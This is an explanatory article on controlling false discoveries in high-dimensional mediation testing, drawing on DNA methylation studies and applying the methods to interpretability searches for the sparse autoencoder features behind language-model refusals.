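# Controlling false discoveries when searching for safety-relevant mechanisms among millions of model components

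## Why does searching millions of components produce false findings?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs from its inputs. In much of the work, researchers pick a behaviour of a language model and search its thousands or millions of internal parts for the few that produce it. A false finding, or false discovery, is a part that the search identifies even though it plays no role in the behaviour.

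Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, liken searching through model components to a standard task in their field, selecting a few variables from a very large pool. They warn that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples and call for multiple-testing methods, which are designed for testing many hypotheses at once. Genomics already relies on such methods because a single experiment can measure hundreds of thousands of sites on the genome.

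### Looking for the parts behind a refusal

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but it declines to write one for cleaning with both together, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace which parts of the model lead to that refusal.

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and neurons process the information at each token. The resulting numbers are called activations. Here, a component is any internal part that a researcher can test separately, whether a head, a neuron, or a connection between two parts.

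Neurons are awkward units to study because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to approximate the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The training penalises both approximation errors and heavy use of the dictionary, so only a few entries are active on any one token. Each entry, called a feature, has its own direction and its own activation on each token, and it also counts as a component. Many features match a concept that a person can name. The dictionaries are large even for small models. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used 32,768 features for a single layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, for the whole of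 Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Among those 30 million features, the researchers found some for particular dangers. These feed more general features, which activate on many kinds of harmful request and trigger the refusal. The researchers then ran 200 varied harmful prompts and sorted the features by average influence. Several dozen features, or one or two in every million, were consistently influential on the prompts the model refused. A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers claim carries out a behaviour, such as the refusal here.

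Such a list would have practical uses. A developer who knows which features carry refusal could monitor them while the model runs, check that they survive the next round of training, or switch them off in a test to see what else depends on them. Lindsey and colleagues hope to assess whether models are fit for their purpose and to flag worrying internal steps that the written answer does not reveal. All of these uses depend on identifying the right features, because monitoring a feature unrelated to refusal would not help a developer track refusal.

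### Mediation in patients and in models

In epidemiology, mediation occurs when an exposure affects an outcome partly through a third variable, called the mediator (Clark-Boucher, Zhou and colleagues, 2023, *Methods for mediation analysis with high-dimensional DNA methylation data*). The part of the effect that passes through the mediator is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect.

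Smoking is the usual example. It changes DNA methylation, the attachment of small chemical groups to DNA, mostly at places called CpG sites. Methylation helps regulate which genes are active, so changing it may be one way smoking causes harm. Laboratory arrays measure more than 850,000 CpG sites at once, and nobody knows beforehand which ones matter. *CoxMDS* (Yao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looked for sites through which smoking might affect survival with lung cancer and selected eight.

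Two numbers describe each candidate. The effect of the exposure on candidate mediator j is α_j, and the effect of candidate j on the outcome, with the exposure held fixed, is β_j. In a linear model the indirect effect is α_j times β_j. A site that smoking alters but that has no bearing on the disease is not a mediator, and neither is a site that affects the disease but that smoking leaves alone. (The hypothesis that a candidate is not a mediator thus covers several cases, and statisticians call it a composite null.)

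The same scheme closely fits a language model. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) pairs a request for the steps to build a bomb with the same request about a cake. The model begins its answer to the bomb request with "I", as in "I am sorry", and its answer to the cake request with "Here". In activation patching, researchers run the model on one prompt, replace a component's activation with its value from the other prompt, and measure how the output changes. Yeo and colleagues openly borrow from epidemiology by calling this a causal mediation technique.

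| Term | Smoking and lung cancer | Refusal in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Smoking | Harmful prompt in place of its harmless twin |
| Candidate mediator j | Methylation at one CpG site | Activation of one SAE feature |
| Outcome | Survival time | First token of the reply, "I" or "Here" |
| α_j | Change in methylation due to smoking | Change in activation between the two prompts |
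| β_j | Effect of that methylation on survival | Effect of that activation on the first token |
| One observation | A patient | A pair of prompts |
| Number of candidates | More than 850,000 on one array | 30 million for Lindsey and colleagues |

### What the error rates count

Suppose a researcher patches one feature on a few hundred prompts and measures the average effect on refusal. Because prompts differ and the sample is finite, the measured effect will almost never be exactly zero, even if the feature has no effect on refusal. The p-value is the probability of a measured effect at least this large if the true effect were zero. If the researcher reports every feature with a p-value below 0.05, each feature with no effect has a 5% chance of being reported. Power is the probability of detecting a true effect of a given size. It rises with the size of the effect and the number of prompts,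 and it falls as the cutoff gets stricter.

A 5% risk of a false finding is tolerable for one test. For 20 independent tests of features that do nothing, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. For 100 tests, it is above 99%. This chance is called the family-wise error rate.

Researchers can often accept a few false findings if these make up a small share of the list. The false discovery proportion is the share of false findings in one particular list, and the false discovery rate (FDR) is that proportion averaged over repetitions of the whole study. Enkhbayar selected 129 of 512 features with a procedure that controls the FDR at 0.1, and wrote that researchers can then report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". But controlling the FDR does not guarantee this for any single list. A procedure that gave a perfect list nine times out of ten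 and a list of pure noise the tenth time would also have an FDR of 0.1, so all 129 features could be false without the researcher knowing.

### A search through a million features

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000,000 features, of which 100 truly affect refusal (a generous number compared with several dozen in 30 million). With 80% power and a cutoff of 0.05, the test picks up 80 of the 100. It also picks up 5% of the 999,900 features that don't affect refusal, which is 49,995. Only about one in 626 of the roughly 50,000 features on the resulting list affects refusal, and the researcher can't tell from the list which ones do.

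The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of tests. Here the cutoff falls from 0.05 to 5 in 100 million. The expected number of false findings drops to 0.05, so the chance of one or more is at most 5%.

The Bonferroni correction reduces statistical power. In a standard two-sided test, 80% power at a cutoff of 0.05 corresponds to a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. To pass the Bonferroni cutoff, a feature needs a measured effect of about 5.45 standard errors, and a feature with a true effect of 2.8 passes roughly four times in a thousand. The expected number of true findings falls from 80 to less than one. Restoring 80% power takes about five times as many prompts, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts.

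The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure aims to control the FDR instead. With m candidates and a target rate q, it works as follows.

1. Compute a p-value for every candidate.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, and call the one at rank k p(k).
3. Compare each p(k) with its own threshold, k times q divided by m.
4. Find the largest k for which p(k) is at or below its threshold.
5. Report the k candidates with the smallest p-values, including any that missed their own threshold further up the list.

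If nearly all of the m candidates do nothing, about mt of them will pass a p-value cutoff of t by chance. If k candidates pass, the estimated share of false findings is therefore mt/k. Keeping that share at or below q requires a threshold t of at most kq/m.

In the example, suppose that q = 0.1 and the 80 true features have very small p-values. At rank 88, the threshold is 88 × 0.1 / 1,000,000, or 8.8 in a million. About 8.8 useless features fall below it by chance, which brings the expected total to 88.8, more than the 88 needed. At rank 89, the expected total is 88.9, just under the 89 needed. The procedure therefore stops near 88 findings, of which about 9 are likely to be false.

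This result depends heavily on the supposition about the 80, though. Features with a true effect of only 2.8 standard errors would rarely have p-values that small, and the procedure would usually yield an empty or very short list. For 80% of the true features to pass, their effects must be about 5.3 standard errors, which takes roughly 3.6 times as many prompts as the original test. Bonferroni would require even more.

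The two corrections can give very different results on real data. *Changes of DNA methylation in smokers and ex-smokers referred for coronary angiography* (Delgado, Moissl-Blanke and colleagues, 2026) compared current smokers with people who had never smoked. In the first group of patients, 1,071 CpG sites passed the Bonferroni-Holm correction, a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni, and 14,403 passed Benjamini-Hochberg. Only 3,000 of the 14,403 passed again in a second group. At q = 0.05, the level of that second test, about 720 of the 14,403 would be expected to be false, but 11,403 failed to replicate. Some of the gap must come from limited power, since the second group had only 249 current smokers and a weak but real difference can easily miss the cutoff. It is impossible to tell from the two counts alone how much of the remaining gap is due to false findings.

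### Chance, bias and the wrong quantity

The Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections limit the false findings that arise by chance when there are too few prompts for the number of candidate components. They don't guard against selecting a component because the measurement is biased, or because the researcher has correctly measured something other than what the claim is about.

Chance is the easiest of the three to quantify. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, asks researchers to state their estimand before testing, meaning the exact quantity they want to estimate, including the population of prompts and the intervention. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard bound then shows that ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) random prompts are enough to estimate the average to within ε, with at most a probability δ of missing. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is 738 prompts. A researcher who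 scans K components and picks the best must use δ/K for each, which for a million components gives 3,501 prompts, about five times as many. This increase is modest per component, but activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component and every prompt, so the full scan would take 3.5 billion runs. Asiaee also notes that chance can enter less visibly when researchers check the results after 100, 500 and 1,000 interventions and stop when they look good, because an ordinary confidence interval does not account for repeated checking.

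The full scan takes so much compute that researchers use approximations, which are a common source of bias. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component, and it covers all of them with two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. It assumes that each effect is linear. Where a feature's true effect is nonlinear, the estimate is wrong, and it may well be wrong in the same direction on the next thousand prompts. In that case, more data makes the wrong estimate look more significant, because the p-value keeps shrinking while the error remains.

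Even a small bias can add false findings at this scale. Delgado and colleagues estimated that their test statistics were spread 1.17 times as widely as theory predicts for sites that smoking does not affect. At the Bonferroni cutoff of the million-feature example, the same inflation would raise the expected number of false findings from 0.05 to about three.

Measuring the wrong quantity is harder to spot, because the number is right. Asiaee tested a reduced version of a small image-recognition network, which kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, by swapping the values of those units between images and checking whether the reduced and full networks still agreed. They agreed 99% of the time when each unit was swapped with probability 0.1, and 69% of the time when the probability was 0.5. Both estimates are sound, and someone claiming that the reduced network "works like" the full one could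 cite either.

Searches for refusal features face the same difficulty in defining refusal. Lindsey and colleagues trace influence back from the opening "I", which they consider a good proxy for the initial decision to refuse because Anthropic trained the model to begin refusals with "I apologize". Yeo and colleagues are more doubtful, since a refusal runs over many tokens. When they used attribution patching to rank all features by their effect on the first token, it often selected irrelevant ones. A feature that makes any first-person answer more likely would rank highly by this measure.

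*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses another measure, the difference between how often a feature activates on harmful prompts that the model refuses and how often it activates on harmless prompts that the model answers. The paper measures activation at the point where the model is about to respond, which helps exclude features that merely react to words in the prompt. This still measures only association, because a feature that activates on dangerous topics at that point without influencing the reply would score as high as one that causes the refusal. Testing more prompts would not distinguish the two.

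## How do you test whether one candidate is a mediator?

A test for mediators must exclude any candidate for which α_j or β_j is zero, such as a feature that activates on dangerous topics without influencing the reply. Statisticians have had such a test since 1982, but it loses most of its power in a genome-wide search, where both effects are zero for nearly all candidates. Much of the later work has tried to fix this problem.

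### The two regressions

Du, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Large-scale Single Mediator Hypothesis Testing*, fit two regressions for each candidate j, where X is the exposure, M_j the candidate and Y the outcome:

M_j = a_j + α_j X + confounders + error

Y = b_j + γ_j X + β_j M_j + confounders + error

Confounders are variables, such as age, that influence more than one of the exposure, mediator and outcome. The first regression estimates α_j, the exposure's effect on the mediator. The second estimates β_j, the mediator's effect on the outcome, and γ_j is the rest of the exposure's effect. If smoking lowers methylation at a site by 0.2 units, and each unit of methylation raises lung function by 0.5, the indirect effect of smoking on lung function is −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1.

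The product estimates a causal effect only under strong assumptions. The regressions must include everything that confounds any pair of the three variables, smoking must not alter a confounder of methylation and lung function, and methylation must have the same effect on lung function in smokers and non-smokers.

Dividing each estimate by its standard error gives two scores, z_α and z_β, which we convert to p-values, p_α and p_β. Under the assumptions above, the errors in the two estimates are independent, and every method below relies on this independence.

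The composite null can hold in three cases, and the methods differ mainly in how they treat these cases. Let π00 be the share of candidates with both effects zero, π10 the share where only α_j is non-zero, and π01 the share where only β_j is non-zero.

### Why the standard tests are too cautious

Sobel's test (1982) divides the estimated product by an approximate standard error. In terms of the two scores, the statistic is z_α z_β / √(z_α² + z_β²), which the researcher compares with a standard normal distribution. The approximation treats the product as linear near the true values of α_j and β_j. When both are zero, the linear approximation is flat, because changing either one alone leaves the product at zero. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) showed in *Large-Scale Hypothesis Testing for Causal Mediation Effects* that the statistic then has half the standard deviation of a standard normal.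 Its absolute value therefore exceeds 1.96 about 0.009% of the time, rather than 5%.

The joint significance test, also called MaxP, is simpler. It takes the larger of p_α and p_β and reports the candidate if it is below the cutoff t. Suppose that smoking strongly changes methylation at a site that does not affect lung function. Then p_α is close to zero and p_β is the larger, so the test reports the site with probability t, which is the intended false positive rate. If both effects are zero, the test reports the site only if both p-values fall below t by chance, which has probability t × t.

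| Effects of the candidate | Share of candidates | Standard deviation of Sobel's statistic | Chance that the larger p-value is below t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only β_j is non-zero | π01 | 1 | t |
| Only α_j is non-zero | π10 | 1 | t |
| Both are zero | π00 | 1/2 | t² |

(The values for a single non-zero effect hold when that effect is strong or the sample is large. Otherwise both tests are cautious there too.)

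Suppose a study has 100,000 candidates, none of them a mediator. For 90,000, both effects are zero, and the other 10,000 have one strong effect. At a cutoff of 0.001, a researcher who treats the larger of the two p-values as an ordinary p-value expects 100,000 × 0.001 = 100 false findings. The candidates with one strong effect produce about 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, but those with no effects produce only 90,000 × 0.001² = 0.09. The true expected total is therefore about 10, a tenth of the researcher's figure.

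A test that produces fewer false findings than planned also misses more mediators than necessary. Raising the cutoff from 0.001 to about 0.0092 would produce the intended 100 false findings. For a mediator with a very strong α_j and a β_j of 2.8 standard errors, this change raises the power from 31% to 58%.

The joint significance test is still in use. *Gene set mediation analysis in high-dimensional epigenetic studies* (2026) counts a gene as a mediator if the larger of its two p-values is below 0.05.

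### Estimating the mix of nulls

The better cutoff depends on the proportions, which are unknown in a real study. But a study with 100,000 candidates contains a lot of information about them. Dai and colleagues use that information in high-dimensional mediation testing (HDMT), which works roughly as follows.

1. Count the candidates for which both p-values are above 0.5. A strong effect rarely gives such a large p-value, so nearly all of these have both effects at zero.
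2. Divide by 0.25, the chance that two uniform p-values both exceed 0.5. In the example the count is about 22,500, which gives the correct 90,000.
3. Count the candidates with p_α above 0.5 and divide by 0.5 to estimate how many have an α_j of zero. Subtracting the 90,000 leaves those for which only β_j is non-zero. Do the same with p_β.
4. Convert the larger p-value, p_max, into (π01 + π10) × p_max + π00 × p_max².

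In the example, a larger p-value of 0.001 becomes 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.000001, or about 0.0001. The formula still assumes that a non-zero effect always produces a p-value below the cutoff, which is unrealistic for weak effects and very strict cutoffs. HDMT therefore has a second version, which estimates from the data how often a non-zero effect produces such a p-value.

Liu and colleagues propose a different test, the Divide-Aggregate Composite-null Test (DACT). If β_j were known to be non-zero, only α_j would need testing, and the right p-value would be p_α. If α_j were known to be non-zero, it would be p_β, and if both were known to be zero, it would be p_max². DACT averages the three, using the estimated proportions as weights: π01 × p_α + π10 × p_β + π00 × p_max².

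This average is not itself a p-value. Suppose the 10,000 single effects in the example are split evenly between the two kinds. For a candidate with a strong α_j, p_α is near zero, so the average is about 0.05 × p_β + 0.9 × p_β², whereas HDMT would give 0.1 × p_β + 0.9 × p_β². A cutoff of 0.001 on the average then lets through about 169 false findings instead of 100. Liu and colleagues recognise that the average departs from a uniform distribution unless non-zero effects are rare. When it does depart, they recalibrate it with an empirical null, Bradley Efron's method of estimating the null distribution from the observed statistics instead of taking it from theory. Whether this recalibration is good enough is an empirical question.

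### Six methods compared

Du and colleagues compared six methods by simulation. Four were Sobel's test, the joint significance test, HDMT and DACT. The fifth was JT-comp, from Huang (2019), *Genome-wide analyses of sparse mediation effects under composite null hypotheses*. It multiplies the two scores and uses the variances of the scores to adjust for the mix of nulls, without estimating the proportion of each null. The sixth was Du and colleagues' own Sobel-comp, which applies the HDMT idea to Sobel's statistic.

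Each simulated study had 100,000 candidates and no mediators. The share of candidates with a single non-zero effect was 0.2% in one scenario and 66% in the other. The table covers simulations with weak effects and 200 people. It gives the actual false positive rate divided by the intended one, averaged over 2,000 simulated studies, so a perfectly calibrated method would score 1 throughout.

| Method | Few effects, cutoff 0.001 | Few effects, cutoff 0.0000005 | Many effects, cutoff 0.001 | Many effects, cutoff 0.0000005 |
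|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Joint significance | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| HDMT | 1.06 | 1.53 | 1.08 | 1.86 |
| Sobel-comp | 0.90 | 2.18 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| JT-comp | 1.11 | 15.40 | 3.48 | 54.96 |
| DACT | 1.46 | 21.94 | 7.16 | 196.51 |

At the strictest cutoff, the Bonferroni cutoff for 100,000 candidates, a calibrated method would report an average of 0.05 false mediators per study. With many effects, DACT reported nearly 10, while HDMT reported about 0.09, which is above 0.05 but far better than the alternatives. DACT's software also failed to return results in many settings with larger samples or stronger effects.

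Du and colleagues recommend Sobel-comp when single effects are rare and HDMT otherwise. Their recommendation of Sobel-comp looks doubtful for genome-wide work. With few but strong effects, 1,000 people and a cutoff of one in a million, Sobel-comp's false positive rate was 19 times the intended rate. HDMT's was 2.3 times the intended rate, and JT-comp's was 638 times.

Du and colleagues knew which simulated candidates were mediators, so they could set each method's cutoff to make its true FDR exactly 0.05. At those cutoffs, HDMT had no more power than the plain joint significance test, and Sobel-comp had no more than Sobel's test, because each corrected method ranks the candidates in the same order as the original test and changes only the cutoff. The corrected methods still improve power in practice, since a researcher who doesn't know which candidates are mediators has no other way to find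 the right cutoff.

Du and colleagues then applied all six methods to data from 963 people in the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA). They looked for CpG sites through which education might affect HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over three months. They tested 228,088 sites with the family-wise error rate set to 0.05. HDMT and JT-comp each identified two sites, DACT identified the same two plus two more, and Sobel-comp identified none. DACT's two extra sites are suspect, given its record in the simulations.

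The two shared sites are more credible. Du and colleagues selected the 228,088 sites from 402,339 by keeping, in each group of correlated sites, the one with the smallest joint significance p-value. This favoured small p-values, but both shared sites' HDMT p-values would also pass the stricter Bonferroni cutoff for all 402,339. The data can't establish the direction of the effect, because the study measured methylation and blood sugar at the same time.

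### Changing the ranking

If HDMT only moves the cutoff, a method that ranks candidates better could find more mediators at the same error rate. Roy and Zhang (2026) try to do this with MLFDR in *Powerful large scale inference in high dimensional mediation analysis*. MLFDR uses the local false discovery rate, which is the probability that a particular candidate is not a mediator, given its two estimates.

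To calculate each candidate's local false discovery rate, MLFDR assumes that the candidates fall into four groups, the three kinds of null and the mediators, and that non-zero effects follow a normal distribution. It alternates between estimating how likely each candidate is to belong to each group and re-estimating the groups' sizes and distributions. A candidate's rate is then the combined probability of the three null groups. MLFDR sorts the candidates from the lowest rate to the highest and reports the longest list whose average rate is at or below q. If the first five rates are 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.35 and q is 0.1, it reports the first four candidates, even though the fourth has a 12% chance of being false, because their average is 0.05. Adding the fifth would raise the average to 0.11.

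MLFDR's ranking can differ from one based on p-values because it accounts for the direction of an effect. If smoking nearly always lowers methylation where it has any effect, a site where smokers have less methylation is a better candidate than one where they have more, by the same amount, even though the p-values are the same.

In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Roy and Zhang found that MLFDR improved power over HDMT by an average of 12% when non-zero effects were common and 9% when they were rare. The average improvements over M-DACT, a revision of DACT that calculates the distribution of the weighted average numerically, were 11% and 7%. These simulations suit MLFDR because the non-zero effects came from the normal distributions it assumes and tended toward one sign.

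MLFDR's advantage varies on real data. Roy and Zhang tested 69,602 combinations of a genetic variant, a CpG site and a gene in prostate cancer samples. At q = 0.01, HDMT reported 137 of these combinations, M-DACT 180 and MLFDR 187. They attribute the small gain over M-DACT to effects that were roughly symmetric around zero. An earlier version of the work, *Powerful Large-scale Inference in High Dimensional Mediation Analysis* (Roy and Zhang, 2024), tested pathways from smoking to gene activity in lung cancer data. At q = 0.05, MLFDR reported 272 pathways, HDMT one and DACT none.

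A longer list is better only if the additions are true, and nobody knows which of the 272 are. Roy and Zhang checked the methods by shuffling the data to break every relationship and counting what was still reported. On the 2024 data, no method reported anything. In a similar check for the 2026 paper, HDMT and MLFDR stayed within their target error rates, while M-DACT reported somewhat too much at low values of q. But shuffling sets both effects to zero for every candidate, and such candidates accounted for only 0.09 of the 10 false findings in the worked example. The check is therefore little help in judging how the methods handle candidates with one strong effect, which are the main source of false findings.

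### Testing fewer candidates

Xu and Chan (2026), in *Two-stage Adaptive Testing of Large-scale Mediation Hypotheses*, reduce the number of tests instead. They first discard candidates for which neither p-value is small, because both effects are probably zero. They then test the rest with an FDR procedure, which has more lenient thresholds because fewer candidates remain.

Using the same data to screen and then to test usually invalidates the test, because candidates that survive the screening already look better than chance. Xu and Chan avoid this with a property of uniform p-values. When both effects are zero and the smaller p-value is s, the larger one, r, is equally likely to fall anywhere between s and 1. Rescaling that interval to 0 to 1 gives a new p-value, (r − s) / (1 − s). This new p-value is uniform whatever s was, so screening on s does not distort it. It is also correct for a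 candidate with one strong effect, since s is then close to zero and the new p-value is nearly r.

The method sets the screening cutoff from the data. It first estimates how many candidates have at least one non-zero effect, then searches for a cutoff that keeps nearly all of them and few others.

Xu and Chan applied the procedure to the Normative Aging Study, which Liu and colleagues had used to look for CpG sites that mediate the effect of smoking on lung function in 603 men. Screening cut 484,613 sites to 3,557, and the second stage reported 23 at q = 0.05. Without the screening, it reported six. On the same p-values, Sobel's test reported one site, the joint significance test five, DACT 19, M-DACT 21, and HDMT 13 or 21 depending on the version. The lists are nested, so they differ only in how many of the weaker sites they include. Earlier studies had already linked one of the two sites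 that only the two-stage test reported, cg23079012, to both smoking and lung function. Xu and Chan know of no earlier report of the other as a mediator.

The stretching can raise a candidate's second-stage p-value even when the evidence for mediation gets stronger. A candidate with p-values of 0.0040 and 0.0041 gets a second-stage p-value of 0.0001. If the 0.0040 were 0.000001 instead, the second-stage p-value would rise to 0.0041. Xu and Chan acknowledge that the new p-value does not always rise and fall with the old one. This does not break the error guarantee, but it is a reason not to rank candidates by their second-stage p-values.

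### Where the repairs fail

HDMT, DACT and MLFDR need accurate estimates of the proportions. *Genome-wide multimediator analyses using the generalized Berk–Jones statistics with the composite test* points out that these proportions depend on the experiment and that researchers cannot observe them. Estimates can differ widely even on one dataset. For the prostate cancer data, HDMT estimated π00 at 0.51, π10 at 0.033 and π01 at 0.41, while MLFDR estimated them at 0.39, 0.004 and 0.59. Under HDMT's formula, a candidate whose larger p-value is 0.001 would get a p-value of about 0.0004 with the first set of estimates and 0.0006 with the second. This difference could move borderline candidates on or off the list, but not the strongest ones.

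The two-stage test also needs an estimate of the share of candidates with neither effect, but only to choose the screening cutoff. A bad estimate reduces power but leaves the FDR guarantee intact, which is an advantage over the mixture methods. The test can still lose all its power, as the Normative Aging Study shows. The estimator Xu and Chan chose put the share of sites with neither effect at 99.93%, but a more common estimator put it at 100%, which would have left nothing to test.

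Small samples are a problem for all of these methods because their guarantees are asymptotic, holding only as the sample grows without limit. At the finite sample sizes Du and colleagues simulated, even HDMT exceeded its strictest cutoff by half or more. Xu and Chan warn that their procedure may be less reliable in small samples. Their simulations used 800 to 1,200 people and 10,000 candidates. The Normative Aging Study falls outside that range, with fewer people and nearly 50 times as many candidates.

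Correlated candidates cause a more basic failure. Du and colleagues say that none of the six methods they compared works when candidates are correlated, because regressing on one candidate at a time leaves out neighbouring sites that may confound β_j. Xu and Chan's test controlled the FDR in simulations with correlated candidates, but they counted a site as a true mediator if the exposure changed it and it was merely correlated with a site that affected the outcome.

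The usual alternative is a joint model, which fits many candidates in one regression. *Differential DNA methylation in blood as potential mediator* (2026), a study of air pollution and markers of Alzheimer's disease, ran DACT alongside four joint models, citing the lack of an established gold standard in the field. Joint models don't remove the composite null. The first version of HIMA, a widely used joint model, treats its p-values as uniform under the null. *Benchmarking high-dimensional mediation methods in epigenome-wide studies* (2026) describes its successor, HIMA2, which uses a mixture null distribution instead.

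## How are a few mediators chosen from hundreds of thousands?

Ordinary regression cannot jointly model 850,000 methylation sites using data from a thousand people, so researchers first reduce the candidates to a short list. Their selection method affects how many mediators they miss and how reliable the subsequent p-values are.

### One at a time or all together

Suppose two neighbouring sites have a correlation of 0.8 and only the first affects lung function, by 0.5 units. A regression on the second site alone gives it an effect of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, because it stands in for its neighbour. A joint model puts all m candidates into the same outcome regression:

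Y = b + γ X + β_1 M_1 + β_2 M_2 + … + β_m M_m + confounders + error

Here β_j is the effect of candidate j with the exposure and every other candidate held fixed. With enough data, the first site would get 0.5 and the second 0. The joint model can also be more precise, because the other mediators explain variation in the outcome that would otherwise count as noise.

With the other candidates held fixed, though, the product α_j β_j is the causal effect through candidate j only if no candidate influences another. If smoking changes site A, site A changes site B, and only site B acts on the lungs, then β_A is zero even though site A lies on the causal path. In *HIMA2*, Perera, Zhang and colleagues (2022) defend the assumption that methylation sites don't influence one another, arguing that a change at one site is unlikely to alter another directly.

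Ordinary regression also needs more people than coefficients. The MESA data on education and blood sugar cover 963 people and 402,339 sites. Infinitely many sets of coefficients fit all 963 blood sugar values exactly, and this would still be true if someone shuffled the values among the people. Even with somewhat fewer sites than people, correlations between sites make the estimates vary widely between samples.

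Fan and Lv (2008) point out in *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space* that chance correlations add to the difficulty. Among 1,000 independent variables measured on 60 people, the highest sample correlation between any two will usually be above 0.5. Researchers usually assume that nearly all the coefficients are zero and search for the few that are not.

### The HIMA pipeline

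*Estimating and testing high-dimensional mediation effects in epigenetic studies* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2016) introduced HIMA (high-dimensional mediation analysis). For a study of N people, it works as follows.

1. Fit a separate outcome regression for each candidate, and keep the 2N/log N candidates with the largest estimated β_j, ignoring the sign. With the natural logarithm, 1,000 people give a short list of 290.
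2. Put the whole short list into one regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero.
3. Refit the survivors by ordinary regression without the penalty. Multiply each p-value by the number of survivors, and report the candidates for which both p_α and p_β are still below 0.05.

Step 1 is sure independence screening, which Fan and Lv devised for regression in general. The length of the list is a convention. Fan and Lv suggested keeping N − 1 or N/log N candidates, mainly to make the list shorter than the number of people, N. The manual for the current software, *hima_classic*, gives N/log N as the default for a continuous outcome.

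The best-known penalty for step 2 is the lasso, which adds λ times the absolute size of each coefficient to the squared error that the regression minimises. With uncorrelated candidates on a standard scale and λ = 0.1, the lasso sets an estimate of 0.08 to zero, as intended, but also shrinks an estimate of 0.5 to 0.4. HIMA instead uses the minimax concave penalty, which shrinks large coefficients less. At its usual setting, the slope of this penalty falls steadily from 0.1 for a coefficient near zero to 0 for a coefficient of 0.3, so the estimate of 0.5 stays at 0.5.

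### HDMA, HIMA2 and a Bayesian alternative

HIMA has no p-value for a candidate that the penalty sets to zero. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Mediation Effects in High-Dimensional Epigenetic Studies*, replaced steps 2 and 3 with a debiased lasso and called the result HDMA. For each candidate on the short list, the debiased lasso predicts M_j from the other candidates and keeps the residual Z_j, the part of M_j that the others cannot account for. It then measures how far the outcome left over after the lasso fit still varies with Z_j, and adds that back:

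debiased β_j = lasso β_j + [sum of Z_j × (Y − lasso prediction)] / [sum of Z_j × M_j]

The sums run over people. In large samples the result is normally distributed around the true β_j, so every candidate on the short list gets a p-value. In simulations with 600 people, 1,000 candidates and strongly correlated neighbours, HDMA detected one of the mediators 95% of the time, compared with 73% for HIMA.

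The original HDMA reports any candidate with both p-values below 0.05, without correcting for the number of candidates tested. HIMA2, from Perera and colleagues, keeps the debiased lasso but first screens candidates on the product of the estimated α_j and β_j, and after the lasso it controls the FDR with the mixture null from HDMT.

| Method | How it shortens the list | How it estimates β_j | How it decides |
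|---|---|---|---|
| HIMA | Largest β_j | Minimax concave penalty, then an ordinary refit | Larger p-value, Bonferroni for the survivors |
| HDMA | Largest β_j | Debiased lasso | Larger p-value, originally uncorrected |
| HIMA2 | Largest α_j β_j | Debiased lasso | Larger p-value, mixture null, FDR control |
| BSLMM | Can include more candidates than people | Bayesian mixture of small and large effects | Probability of a large effect |

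Perera and colleagues simulated five mediators among 5,000 uncorrelated candidates, with a target FDR of 0.05. With 300 people, HIMA2 found 80% of the mediators, at an FDR of 0.063. HIMA found 62% at 0.032, and HDMA 77% at 0.30. (HDMA does much better with an FDR cutoff added, according to *Benchmarking high-dimensional mediation methods in epigenome-wide studies*.)

Perera and colleagues also looked for sites through which smoking affects lung function in 1,042 blood samples from CARDIA, a long-running study of young adults. The study recorded smoking first, methylation five years later and lung function five years after that, so the order of events is clearer than in MESA. HIMA2 selected two sites, and HIMA selected one of the two. Neither selected cg05575921, which HIMA had selected in the Normative Aging Study. Smoking clearly changed methylation at that site in CARDIA too, but the site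 showed no significant effect on lung function. Perera and colleagues suggest that the CARDIA participants, who were about 30 years younger, varied too little in lung function to reveal an effect. Another possible explanation is that the earlier finding was false.

*Bayesian Shrinkage Estimation of High Dimensional Causal Mediation Effects in Omics Studies*, by Song, Zhou and colleagues, presents the main alternative to these pipelines, the Bayesian sparse linear mixed model (BSLMM). It assumes that most effects come from a narrow normal distribution around zero and a few from a wide one, and it ranks candidates by the probability, given the data, that their effects came from the wide distribution. MLFDR also uses such a mixture, but it starts from a separate pair of estimates for each candidate, whereas BSLMM estimates every β_j jointly. Because the assumed distributions pull most estimates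 toward zero, the model gives usable estimates even when candidates outnumber people.

### Selecting and testing on the same data

HIMA's last step corrects only for the candidates that survived the earlier steps, perhaps a dozen tests instead of 850,000. This would be valid if the researcher had chosen those candidates before seeing the data. But they survived partly because of their estimates in these same people, so chance variation that helped them survive also affects the refit. Clark-Boucher and colleagues therefore warn that the refitted p-values are likely to be too small.

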